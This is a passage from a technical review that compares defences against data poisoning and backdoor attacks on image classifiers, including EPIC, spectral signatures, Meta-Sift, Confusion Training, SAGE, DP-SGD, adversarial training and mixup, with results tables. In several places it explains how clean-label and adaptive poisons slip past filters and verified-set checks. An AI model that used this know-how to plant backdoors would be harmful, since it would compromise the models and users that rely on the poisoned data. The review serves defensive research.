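Here $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$'s loss with respect to the input of the last layer, which is quick to compute and captures most of the variation in the full gradient. An ordinary image shares a medoid with its close neighbours, but an isolated image is far from all the others, so making it its own medoid greatly reduces the total distance. Finding the best set is intractable, so EPIC uses a fast approximation that adds one medoid at a time.

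EPIC does not need to know the number of poisons, but the defender has to choose how many medoids to use, how long to warm up and how often to drop examples. Yang and colleagues set the medoids at 10%, 20% or 30% of the data, with warm-ups of 10, 20 and 30 passes. They tested EPIC and the two 2018 filters on 100 CIFAR-10 datasets poisoned by gradient matching, with a budget of 8/255 and 200 passes of training:

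| Defence | Attack success | Test accuracy | Minutes | Multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94.95% | 78 | 1.0 |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 92.99% | 202 | 2.6 |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.88% | 153 | 2.0 |
| EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.3% | 92.50% | 110 | 1.4 |
| EPIC, 20% medoids | 1.0% | 89.71% | 95 | 1.2 |
| EPIC, 30% medoids | 0.7% | 87.05% | 88 | 1.1 |

On these figures, EPIC with 10% medoids beats activation clustering in every column, but spectral signatures is half a point more accurate than EPIC. Using more medoids makes EPIC faster, because it drops more examples and trains on fewer, but also lowers accuracy by up to 7.9 points. Yang and colleagues call the loss slight, which is fair only for the mildest setting.

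They also tested Deep k-NN, but only with 40 passes of training, where the attack succeeded 25% of the time without a defence and 21% with Deep k-NN. Deep k-NN took 145 minutes, compared with 15 for ordinary training, which suggests that a practical neighbour search can take far longer than the feature pass.

EPIC did best in transfer learning, where it cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 86% to 1% and Feature Collision's from 40% to 0%, with no loss of accuracy. In training from scratch on Tiny-ImageNet, it cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 40% to 0%, but accuracy fell from 61.8% to 57.5%. With its perturbation budget doubled to 16/255, the gradient-matching attack succeeded 90% of the time without a defence, 10% with EPIC at 10% medoids and 0% with EPIC at 20% medoids.

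Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the loss, training with EPIC stays close to training on the full data. This limits the damage to the model's performance but does not bound how many attacks succeed, so EPIC is not a certified defence. Their threat model allows the attacker to know about EPIC, but they tested only poisons from the standard versions of the attacks. An adaptive attacker would need effective poisons whose gradients form clusters, so that EPIC does not remove them as isolated points. Yang and colleagues argue that making such poisons would take a lot of computation and might weaken the attack, but they leave one possible method, choosing better base images, for future work.

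### When trigger images share the features of their class

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples of a class separate in feature space. The 2018 argument for this assumption depended on the poisons being mislabelled. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a poison resembles the class it came from, which the network must distinguish from the target class to classify clean images correctly. So a stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign still has the features of a stop sign.

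In a clean-label backdoor attack, the poison is a real speed-limit sign with a trigger added, so it shares its natural features with the rest of its class. Only the trigger can distinguish it, and only to the extent that the network has learned to respond to the trigger. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way to evade their filter, because an attacker who does not control training would have to make poisons that activate the network as the target class does. A clean-label attacker can mostly do this by starting with images from the target class.

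*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of spectral signatures on clean-label poisons that do not show the trigger. The filter was told which class was poisoned and set to flag 135 of 800 images, 100 of which were poisons. It found no poisons for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them in its best case. Deleting 135 images at random would have caught about 17 poisons on average, so the filter did worse than chance for most pairs. The poisons evidently lay nearer the middle of the class than ordinary images did, at least along the direction that the filter examined.

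*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses triggers that push an image towards the chosen class even on a clean network. When 10% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned and the labels were correct, the attack succeeded 92% of the time, and accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.9%. The poisoned images' spectral scores did not stand out on any of four datasets.

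This is weaker evidence against spectral signatures than it appears, because Huang and colleagues computed the top direction from clean images alone. The original filter works because the poisons turn that direction towards them. In the two-feature class, the clean images would give the first feature as the top direction, and even the ten poisons that the original filter catches would score near zero. Even a filter that removed every poison would have left much of the attack in place, because similar triggers fooled networks with no poison in their training data between 41% and 76% of the time, depending on which network generated the triggers.

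Even when poisoned images have false labels, a subtle trigger, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, can leave them poorly separated from clean images in feature space, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021).

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that spectral signatures and activation clustering cut the success of gradient matching, a clean-label attack, from 45% to about 10%. The filters may have removed some of the few poisons that mattered. The loss of two to four points of accuracy suggests that they also removed many other images, and training on less data could have disrupted the attack. Either way, a filter can be useful against correctly labelled poisons without cleanly separating them from the rest of the data.

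SPECTRE and EPIC address this problem in different ways. SPECTRE still assumes that poisons are separable from clean data, but it can detect a much smaller separation. It cannot help if the features contain no difference to amplify. EPIC uses gradients during training instead of finished features, because a poison has to act differently from its neighbours during training in order to work. Yang and colleagues tested EPIC on one clean-label backdoor, Sleeper Agent, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The trigger's success rate fell from 79% to 12%. Accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.3%, a greater loss than in any of the targeted attacks at their main settings.

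### A 2026 test on spiking networks

Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Poisoning*, tried the two 2018 filters on spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses instead of continuous values. The data came from event cameras, which record when each pixel becomes brighter or darker. Every label stayed correct, and the trigger changed only the timing of these events, so adding them up over time gives exactly the same picture with or without the trigger. In five of six combinations of dataset and network, at least one version of the trigger worked on every test input.

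The team set each filter to flag 1% of clean recordings and measured its recall. Activation clustering found no poisons in any of the six combinations when the trigger packed all the events into a short burst. It did better in a few cases with a trigger that moves events towards the start, but most of those results depended on a single run out of three. Spectral signatures found every burst poison in two of the three convolutional networks. In the same two networks, it found 100% and 83% of the poisons with the other trigger. It was unreliable everywhere else. A control experiment ruled out that it had only detected a difference in how the clean and poisoned recordings were prepared.

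Spectral signatures can therefore detect a trigger even when the poisons are correctly labelled, but success depended on the network and the dataset, and six combinations are too few to say why. In one of the two successful cases, 48 of the 97 recordings in the class were poisons. The original rule, which deletes 1.5 times as many examples as there are poisons, would have discarded 72 of the 97 recordings, including about half of the clean ones.

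Some of the failures may come from how the team adapted the filters. Both filters need one fixed list of features per recording, so the team averaged each unit's pulses over time, which removes much of the timing information that the trigger changes. A check on how the events were spread over time, which needs no network, found 93% to 100% of the poisons at the same false positive rate. However, its designers knew what kind of trigger to look for, and Riaño and colleagues warn that an adaptive attacker could preserve the statistics it measures.

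## Defences that rely on verified examples

The outlier filters must estimate what clean data look like from a dataset that may itself be poisoned. A defender who has already checked some examples can compare the rest with those. But checking takes human labour and is unreliable against clean-label poisons.

### What a verified set buys

Most of these defences need only examples that someone has confirmed to be clean. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that, when pasted onto clean images, makes the model put them into one class. The defender then retrains the model on clean images with this pattern and their correct labels to unlearn the backdoor. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) push a suspect model's features away from their original values while keeping its accuracy steady on a few verified images. This preserves the model's ability to classify but not the backdoor.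 The method countered every backdoor attack they tested and reduced accuracy by at most 2%. It needed 500 verified images for CIFAR-10 (1% of the dataset) and about 32,000 for ImageNet (2.5%).

*De-Pois* (2021) describes a filter that trains one model to imitate another trained on clean data, then compares the two models' predictions to pick out poisons. It needs far more verified data than most of the other methods that Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, list:

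| Defence | Verified clean examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based detector | 100 | Flag poisoned images |
| MW-Net | 100 | Decide how much each training example counts |
| MNTD | 1,000 | Judge whether a model contains a backdoor |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 | Find and remove a backdoor |
| I-BAU | 1,000 | Remove a backdoor |
| De-Pois | 20% of the training set (10,000 images for CIFAR-10) | Flag poisoned examples |

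De-Pois performs worse with fewer verified examples. Its F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, averaged more than 0.9 across four kinds of attack. Han and colleagues report that the score falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share shrinks towards 0.5%, which would be 250 CIFAR-10 images.

Inspection time grows in proportion to the number of images. At one minute each, 100 images take under two hours and 10,000 take about 167 hours, or four working weeks. Defenders can sometimes avoid inspection altogether. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) suggest that defenders take and label their own photographs. Lukas and Kerschbaum point out that some sources restrict who can post and so deserve more trust. These options are practical for pictures of dogs but much less so for scans of a rare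 disease.

### What inspectors miss

If the verified images have to come from the suspect dataset, someone must be able to recognise a poison. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *META-SIFT*. They built 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 100 poisons from a different attack in each set. Forty-eight annotators from three data-labelling companies, three per set, looked at each image beside its label and judged whether the image was clean and matched the label.

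When the attack changed the labels, with or without changing the images, the annotators caught about 90% of the poisons. When it changed only the images, they missed over 86%. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would have missed 90%. The annotators also flagged 9.13% of the clean images, on average across all the attacks. At these rates, about 904 of the 1,000 images would pass inspection, including 86 poisons, so the poisoned share would fall only from 10% to 9.5%.

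The 86% figure comes from five of the sixteen attacks, or about 15 of the 48 annotators. All five were backdoors, three of them versions of Narcissus, so the study didn't test whether people can spot the poisons of a targeted attack. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues leave open how much resolution matters.

### A few poisons among the verified images

Zeng and colleagues also measured what happens when poisons slip into the verified set:

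| Defence | Bad examples in the verified set | Measure | With a clean set | With the contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based detector | 1 of 100 | Recall | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | Telling poisoned models from clean ones (chance is 50%) | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success | 18.83% | 62.67% |
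| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Test accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

They conclude that less than 1% of poison in the verified set can ruin these defences, but only the I-BAU test used less than 1%. The first two tests used exactly 1%, and MW-Net lost about nine points of accuracy only after a fifth of its set was mislabelled. The tests also used ordinary backdoors with false labels or plain mislabelling, which annotators usually catch. Clean-label poison is much more likely to get past annotators, but the experiment did not measure how much damage it would do in a verified set.

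A small verified set is less likely to contain poisoned examples. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned and inspection catches almost nothing, a random sample of 100 images has about a 37% chance of being free of poison, while a sample of 1,000 almost always contains some.

### Meta-Sift selects the clean images automatically

Zeng and colleagues propose replacing the inspectors with an algorithm, Meta-Sift. It does not have to find every clean image, only a thousand or so that are certainly clean. They reason that a model trained on the clean part of a dataset will predict the poisoned part badly. So Meta-Sift looks for the subset $B$ that, used for training, gives the largest total error on everything left out:

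$$\max_B \sum_{i\notin B} L(\theta_B, z_i), \qquad \theta_B=\arg\min_\theta \sum_{j\in B} L(\theta, z_j)$$

Here $z_i$ is an image with its label, $L$ is the prediction error, called the loss, and $\theta_B$ is the model trained on $B$. Each class must contribute equally to $B$, and $B$ must contain most of the data, on the assumption that poisons are a minority. Nobody could train a model on every possible subset, so Meta-Sift approximates the search:

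1. Train a network for one pass over the whole dataset, counting all images equally.
2. Make a second pass, in which a small extra network learns to give each image a weight between 0 and 1 according to the main network's loss on it. Images that the main network predicts badly tend to get lower weights.
3. Repeat both passes with different random seeds to produce five such pairs of networks.
4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur the images, have each pair weigh its own altered copy, and average the weights.
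5. Keep the images with the highest average weights in each class.

On CIFAR-10, the five runs took about 100 seconds each, a little over eight minutes in total. Ordinary training took 5,411 seconds on similar hardware, so the selection added less than a tenth to the training time. In tests with 12 attacks, three of them clean-label, the 1,000 selected images never included a poisoned image. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU worked about as well with these images as with images known to be clean.

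Simpler methods of selecting clean images can do far worse than chance. One method reconstructs a typical image of each class from a trained network and keeps the real images closest to it. When the team used it to select 100 clean images from the class that Narcissus had attacked, all 100 were poisons. Because the Narcissus trigger resembles the attacked class, the poisons probably looked more typical than the clean images.

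That result also raises a doubt about the reasoning behind Meta-Sift. A Feature Collision poison should have a high loss on a clean model, because the model would classify the altered dog as a fish. But a Narcissus poison is a real dog with a trigger that makes it look even more like a dog to a network, so it should have a low loss. Meta-Sift still avoided these poisons on CIFAR-10. On a dataset of traffic signs, it did less well against Narcissus than against attacks that change labels, and its selection stayed highly precise only up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data.

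Zeng and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks by adding noise to the poisons. In one test, the noise was meant to lower the poisons' loss on a clean model, and in another, to raise the weights that trained copies of Meta-Sift gave them. The top 1,000 images remained clean in both tests. In the second, the defender trained new networks on the altered data, so poisons designed against the old networks no longer scored highly enough to be selected. An attacker who anticipated the retraining would have a much harder optimisation problem, and Zeng and colleagues leave open whether it can be solved.

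### Confusion Training

Qi and colleagues use their verified images to make a network forget how to classify. They start with a network trained on the suspect data, backdoor included. They then continue training on two kinds of batch at once, one from the suspect data with its given labels and one of verified clean images with random wrong labels. The combined loss is

$$\ell = \frac{\ell_{\text{suspect}} + (\lambda-1)\,\ell_{\text{confusion}}}{\lambda}$$

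where $\lambda$ is large enough for the wrongly labelled images to count for more. They choose new wrong labels at every step, so the network cannot memorise them.

This training destroys the link between a dog's appearance and the label "dog". It leaves the link between the trigger and the attacker's label intact, because the verified images never contain the trigger. The trained network therefore misclassifies most clean training images but still gives the poisons their training labels, so the defender flags images whose predicted label matches their training label. Qi and colleagues run several rounds, each time setting aside the images with the highest loss so that the poisons make up a growing share of the rest. They flag images only in classes that a separate statistical test marks as suspicious.

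By default, the method uses 2,000 verified images for CIFAR-10. These images don't need class labels, because the backdoored network classifies ordinary images accurately enough to supply them. Against two clean-label backdoor attacks, CL and SIG, the method flagged every poisoned image, along with 0.7% and 0.3% of clean images respectively. After retraining on the remaining images, attack success fell from 99.8% to 0.9% for CL and from 80.2% to 0.1% for SIG.

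Unlike many teams, Qi and colleagues also ran the filter on data with no poison at all:

| Verified images | Clean data flagged | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| 250 | 12.5% | 94.1% | 92.1% |

With 250 verified images instead of 2,000, the filter discarded nearly six times as much clean data, but accuracy fell by only another 0.1 points. The filter still caught every CL and SIG poison, though its recall fell against backdoors designed to hide in feature space, in one case to 84%. Except against those backdoors, a defender who can spare the clean data would gain little from verifying the larger set.

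Confusion Training's reliability also depends on the network's architecture. It was stable with two of the four architectures tested and often failed with the other two. Qi and colleagues tested it only against backdoors, whose poisons share a trigger that the network can keep recognising. The poisons in a targeted attack need not share a pattern, and the method was much less reliable against them in Han and colleagues' later comparison.

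### SAGE and a vote among 22 examples

Clean examples show only what normal data look like, so a defender who has only these must treat anything unusual as suspect. Han and colleagues add a few confirmed poisons, which show where the attack lies in feature space. Their default verified set for CIFAR-10 has two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons, 22 images in all. A classifier trained on so few images would memorise them, so their method, SAGE, does not train on the verified set and only measures similarity to it.

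The features come from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes that is separate from the data under attack. Each training step uses 200 images as references and 600 as queries. The network predicts each query's class from the labels of the references, weighted by similarity, and training improves the features until images of the same class lie close together. Once trained, the network is frozen, and the defender replaces the class labels with verdicts. For a suspect image $i$, the score is

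$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

where $G$ is the verified set, $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the features of $i$ and $j$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The scale $\tau$, which the network learns during training, controls how strongly the closest examples dominate. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5.

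Suppose the verified set contains one poison and two clean images, A and B, and $\tau$ is 13. A suspect image has a similarity of 0.9 to the poison, 0.7 to A and 0.5 to B. If the poison's vote has a weight of 1, A's has a weight of $e^{13(0.7-0.9)} = 0.074$ and B's has a weight of $e^{13(0.5-0.9)} = 0.006$. The score is 1/(1 + 0.074 + 0.006) = 0.93, so SAGE removes the image. If the similarities were 0.7 to the poison, 0.8 to A and 0.5 to B, the score would be 0.21 and SAGE would keep the image.

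The scale $\tau$ matters more when clean examples outnumber poisons by ten to one. Suppose a suspect image has the same similarity to each of the two verified poisons, and the same similarity to each of the 20 clean images. SAGE removes it only if its similarity to the poisons is higher by at least $\ln(10)/\tau$, which is 0.18 when $\tau$ is 13. Han and colleagues report a learned value of about 13 in one table and about 3.5 in another for what appears to be the same configuration. At 3.5, the required difference is 0.66, which is very large for cosine similarity.

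SAGE takes little compute. Training the feature network took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and the same network served for every attack and dataset. Scoring 50,000 images took four minutes. Against the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, SAGE caught at least 480 of 500 poisons on average, and between about half and two thirds of the images it removed were poisons. The reason it works is less clear. The network learned to group images by class and was not trained on any poisons, so one would expect it to place an altered dog among the other dogs. Han and colleagues argue that the features should carry over because the datasets have similar visual statistics. That may explain why the features still group dogs together, but it doesn't explain why they separate altered dogs from unaltered ones.

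SAGE's performance depended heavily on which clean images the defender verified. With the same number from every class, SAGE found most poisons using two confirmed poisons and wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images. With clean images drawn at random, it needed about five confirmed poisons and removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. This is likely because random draws miss some classes. Twenty images drawn at random from ten equal classes leave, on average, 1.2 classes with no verified image, so the thousands of images in such a class have no clean example from their own class to help identify them as clean. Balancing the classes takes a defender almost no extra work, because clean-label attackers leave the class labels correct. The figure of 180 to 220 may be optimistic, though, since the main results for the same three attacks imply about 350 to 500 clean images removed.

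Han and colleagues assume that the clean verdicts are correct and did not test what happens when they are wrong, but the formula gives some idea. If one supposedly clean image were a poison, and a suspect were equally similar to all three poisons, the suspect's score could not exceed 2/3, and SAGE could still remove it. With two such mistakes, the score could not exceed 1/2, and the votes of the real clean images would bring it below the threshold.

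Han and colleagues discuss adaptive attackers but tested none. An attacker could try to make the poisons less similar to the verified poisons or more similar to the verified clean images. They see two obstacles to this: the attacker lacks the feature network's weights and does not know which examples the defender will verify. The first obstacle seems weak because anyone can train a similar network on CIFAR-100 in half an hour, though nobody has tested whether poisons designed against the copy would fool the original. They consider a third strategy more fundamental, in which the attacker makes the poisons differ from one another so that two confirmed ones would be little help in finding the rest. Each poison would probably be less effective, but how much less is unknown.

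### Where confirmed poisons come from

SAGE needs at least one confirmed poison in the verified set. Without one, every $g_j$ and every score is zero, so SAGE removes nothing. Until somebody finds an attack, it therefore neither reduces accuracy nor offers protection.

In the experiments, the researchers had made the poisons themselves, so they could simply pick two. Han and colleagues suggest that real defenders would get theirs from data forensics, incident investigations, or inspection by experts or crowds. Inspection takes a lot of work if nothing has gone wrong yet. When 1% of the data is poisoned, even a perfect inspector has to look at about 200 images to find two poisons. At the 14% detection rate from the annotator study, it would take about 1,400 images, and the inspector would also flag some 130 clean ones, with no obvious way to tell them from the two poisons. An expert with better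 tools might do well, but no published measurement like the annotator study supports that. So although SAGE uses 22 images, somebody may have to examine far more. If the data contain no poison, the inspector has no natural point at which to stop.

An incident makes the search much easier, because it reveals the target. Suppose a deployed model has classified a fish as a dog, and the developer suspects an attack. Only training images labelled "dog" could have been clean-label poisons for this target, and in a collision or polytope attack they should lie near the fish in feature space. *PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues, 2026) uses this to trace poisons. It splits the features of training images from the wrongly predicted class into two groups with k-means, then measures the distance from the target to the centre of each group. The nearer group should contain the poisons.

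Abomakhleb and colleagues report 99% precision and 95% recall against Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet, a common type of image network. These figures are for a neighbourhood of 25 images around the target and an $\epsilon$ of 0.2. If that is a perturbation budget on a scale from 0 to 1, it equals 51/255, over six times the usual 8/255, and such large changes might be visible. Bullseye Polytope places its poisons around the target by design, so the result is little evidence of how the defence would perform against gradient matching, whose poisons need not be near the target. The researchers also contradict themselves on the decisive step, because they assign the poisons to the nearer group in their introduction, as their reasoning requires, but to the farther one in their detailed rule.

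Tracing also requires the developer to know that the error came from an attack. Even with no attack, a model with 95% accuracy misclassifies 500 of 10,000 ordinary test images. If the developer traced one of these errors, one of the two groups would still be nearer the target, so the method would flag clean images. The developer could check the suspects by retraining without them to see whether the model then classifies the fish correctly, but this requires a training run for each incident. Any poisons confirmed this way could serve as SAGE's verified examples for finding the rest.

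## Training methods that tolerate poisoned data

A developer who has no images verified as clean and none confirmed as poisoned can still change how the model trains. Four methods keep every training example and try to limit how much the poisons can change the model: clipping gradients, training against poisons the developer creates, mixing images together, and adding noise to images. These methods don't identify poisoned examples, so this section compares them on attack success, clean accuracy, training time and assumptions.

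### Clipping each example's gradient

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, compared the gradients of clean and poisoned examples. The poisons' gradients were longer on average and pointed in different directions. Hong and colleagues proposed limiting both differences, which they call gradient shaping, and tested the idea with an existing algorithm, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Privacy researchers designed DP-SGD to stop a model from revealing whether a particular example was in its training data. It does this by limiting each example's influence on the model, which is also what a defender against poisons wants. (Differential privacy also comes with a formal guarantee against poisoning, but a weak one at realistic numbers of poisons.)

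For a batch of $B$ examples, the standard update is

$$\bar g_i=\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\;\|g_i\|_2/C)},\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bar g_i+z\Big)$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$, $\theta$ the network's weights, $\eta$ the step size and $C$ the clipping norm, the greatest length that the defender allows. A gradient longer than $C$ shrinks to length $C$ and keeps its direction, while a shorter one does not change. The last term, $z$, is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ in each component, and the defender sets the noise multiplier $\sigma$.

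Suppose a batch has ten examples whose gradients have only two components, and the clipping threshold $C$ is 2. Nine clean examples each have the gradient (0.9, 1.2), with length 1.5, and one poison has (6, −8), with length 10. Clipping leaves the clean gradients unchanged and divides the poison's by five, to (1.2, −1.6). The clean gradients sum to 10.8 in the second component. The poison would cancel 8 of that without clipping, but cancels only 1.6 with it. However, an attacker who put five such poisons in the batch would cancel 8 again, even after clipping.

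Hong and colleagues tested DP-SGD against Feature Collision by retraining small models on data that contained a single poison. They gave the attacker 100 candidate images per target and counted the attack as successful if any of the resulting poisons worked at any point during retraining. On a dataset of shopping records, clipping gradients without adding noise cut the success rate from 47% to 9%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it cut the rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. A setting with noise gave the same protection and lost only 15% of the accuracy, presumably because it used a looser clip.

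The defence did much worse when the attacker could add more poisons. On the shopping records, clipping alone never brought the success rate below 94%. It only raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.1 to 5.4, much as in the ten-example batch. Adding enough noise cut the success rate to 7% for a logistic regression and 0% for a small neural network, but the models lost 75% and 61% of their accuracy. Hong and colleagues attribute this loss to the constant noise level, because clean gradients shrink as the model learns and the same noise eventually outweighs them. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length of the previous pass, but leave this for future work.

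Sources disagree about the computing overhead of DP-SGD. Hong and colleagues list it as adding none, but give no training times. The later diffusion study, by a different team with the same first author, puts the increase in computation at an order of magnitude. Some extra computation is hard to avoid because DP-SGD has to obtain each example's gradient separately before clipping it, whereas ordinary training needs only the total gradient of a batch.

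In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) measured training times only 1.01 to 1.06 times those of ordinary training, but their version clips the gradient of the whole batch rather than of each example. In the ten-example batch, that would shorten the unclipped total of (14.1, 2.8) without changing its direction, so the poison would keep its full share of influence. The Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded 85% to 100% of the time against this version, which is only weak evidence against clipping each example.

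### Whether a poison needs a strong gradient

Clipping affects only gradients longer than $C$, so it helps most if poisons have unusually long ones. A single Feature Collision poison plausibly does, because the network's error on it is large at first, and large errors produce long gradients. In one attack that Hong and colleagues followed through retraining, the poison's gradient was on average 7.5 times as long as a clean one. DP-SGD reduced the ratio to 1.1, and the attack failed.

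Their broader evidence comes from cruder poisons. They laid images of coats over images of dresses and kept the label "dress", and they pasted white squares onto assorted clothing and labelled all of it "coat". Many of these labels are wrong, which would produce long gradients even without an attack. The difference in gradient length still faded for the white squares as the network learned to recognise them.

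Attacks with many poisons don't need a strong gradient from each one. Gradient matching aligns only the direction of the poisons' combined gradient with that of the mislabelled target, not its magnitude. If the gradients of 500 poisons point the same way, each needs only a five-hundredth of the magnitude that one mislabelled target would produce. A Narcissus poison, whose trigger resembles its own class, may have a weak gradient from the start.

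Hong and colleagues also found that clipping made one attack more damaging. It was an indiscriminate attack on a linear model, using 4,320 poisons that were copies of three images. The model lost 18% of its accuracy with ordinary training and 22% with a clipping norm of 2. So the strong-gradient argument applies to attacks that rely on one or a few poisons, and it gives a defender little reason to expect clipping to stop the 500-poison attacks in the standard benchmark.

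### Practising against home-made poisons

Adversarial training is the best-established defence against test-time attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a finished model. The developer makes such inputs during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Geiping and colleagues, several of whom had created the gradient-matching attack, adapted this to poisoning. Their method changes what happens to each batch:

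1. Split the batch at random into a poison group, with about three quarters of the images, and a target group.
2. Find the most common label in the poison group and pretend that an attacker wants the targets to receive it.
3. Alter the poison group within a chosen perturbation budget so that training on it would push the network towards that mistake.
4. Put the groups back together and train on all the images with their correct labels.

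The network therefore trains on poisons and targets together and has to classify both correctly. The defender crafts each set of poisons in only five steps, compared with 250 in the original gradient-matching attack. But each step is more effective because the defender uses the network's exact current weights, which a real attacker has to guess.

After this training, Bullseye Polytope's poisons no longer clustered around the target. The network assigned those that remained nearby to the target's class, despite their labels. In the dog-and-fish case, it would treat a poison as a mislabelled fish and still classify the target as a fish.

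Geiping and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10, each time using the same kind of attack for practice as the attacker used:

| Attack | What the victim trains | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after | Multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Everything, from scratch | 90% → 0% | 92.0% → 88.3% | 16 |
| MetaPoison | Everything, from scratch | 70% → 10% | 86.1% → 81.3% | 4.5 |
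| Bullseye Polytope | Everything, from a trained network | 80% → 0% | 91.9% → 88.5% | 3.6 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% → 10% | 92.0% → 88.6% | 4.9 |

Most of these rates come from 20 attempts, so a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. Five crafting steps on three quarters of each batch, plus the normal update, should take about 4.75 times the computation of normal training, and most of the measured times are close to that. Gradient matching takes far longer, probably because each of its crafting steps differentiates a gradient.

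Where possible, these tests used adaptive attackers, who trained their own network with the same defence and settings and then made poisons for it. Geiping and colleagues also let the attacker simulate the defence's random poisons while crafting its own, but this weakened the attack. Few of the filters were tested against an attacker who knew this much about the defence.

For small perturbations, training against gradient matching protected better against several other attacks than training against those attacks themselves. It cut Feature Collision's success rate to 0% instead of 15%, and a hidden-trigger backdoor's to 3% instead of 25%. At this perturbation size, these results are evidence against the concern, raised by Hong and colleagues in their later diffusion study, that the defence could overfit to the attack used in training.

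The objection holds for visible patches. When Geiping and colleagues trained with patches of random noise, the success rate of a noise-patch trigger fell from 70% to 30%, but that of a trigger shaped like a browser logo fell only from 80% to 66%. In a separate test using features from a network trained on another dataset, the Convex Polytope attack also still succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 90% without the defence.

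Training with practice poisons is also a poor choice where a filter already works. When the victim retrained only the last layer, the spectral signatures filter stopped every Bullseye Polytope attack, kept accuracy at 92.1% and took 1.1 times as long as ordinary training. The practice-poison defence let 10% of attacks through, with 88.6% accuracy and nearly five times the training time. However, the team gave the filter the exact number of poisons, which a real defender would not know.

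### Mixing images together

Geiping and colleagues got their best overall results against patch triggers with their simplest method, which was to paste a patch from one training image onto another and mix the two labels to match. The attack success rate fell to about 26% for both the noise patch and the logo, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, and training took no longer than usual. Searching for the most harmful patch instead took 22 times as long as ordinary training and hardly helped.

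Pasting patches this way is identical to CutMix, one of several augmentation techniques that developers already use to improve accuracy. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, had tested a group of them as defences. The simplest, mixup, blends two images and their labels in the same proportion:

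$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$, a photo of a dog and a photo of a truck become a double exposure labelled "70% dog, 30% truck". CutMix uses the same label rule but pastes a rectangle of the truck photo over the dog photo, covering a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its area. Cutout blanks out a rectangle and keeps the label. MaxUp makes several altered copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest current loss.

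A targeted attack can leave the target in a small region that the network assigns to the attacker's class, surrounded by examples of the target's own class. Mixup should smooth away such regions, because it trains the network to change its prediction gradually along the line between any two examples.

Borgnia and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch with gradient matching, using 500 poisons and a budget of 16/255. Their adaptive attacker made the poisons on a network trained with the same defence as the victim's:

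| Defence | Success, ordinary attack | Success, adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

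The title's claim holds only for the milder techniques, which lose less than a point of accuracy but let an adaptive attacker succeed at least 60% of the time. Four-image mixup and MaxUp protect better but lose 4.6 and 6.0 points. DP-SGD with the larger noise setting seemed to protect almost perfectly until the attacker adapted to it, and it lost more than ten points of accuracy.

CutMix appears to do better against the adaptive attacker than against the ordinary one. With only 20 targets, the standard error of a rate is up to 11 points, so the difference may be due to chance. But Borgnia and colleagues give a reason why CutMix might resist adaptation better than mixup. A mixup image still contains the attacker's whole perturbation, only fainter, while CutMix removes a part that the attacker cannot predict.

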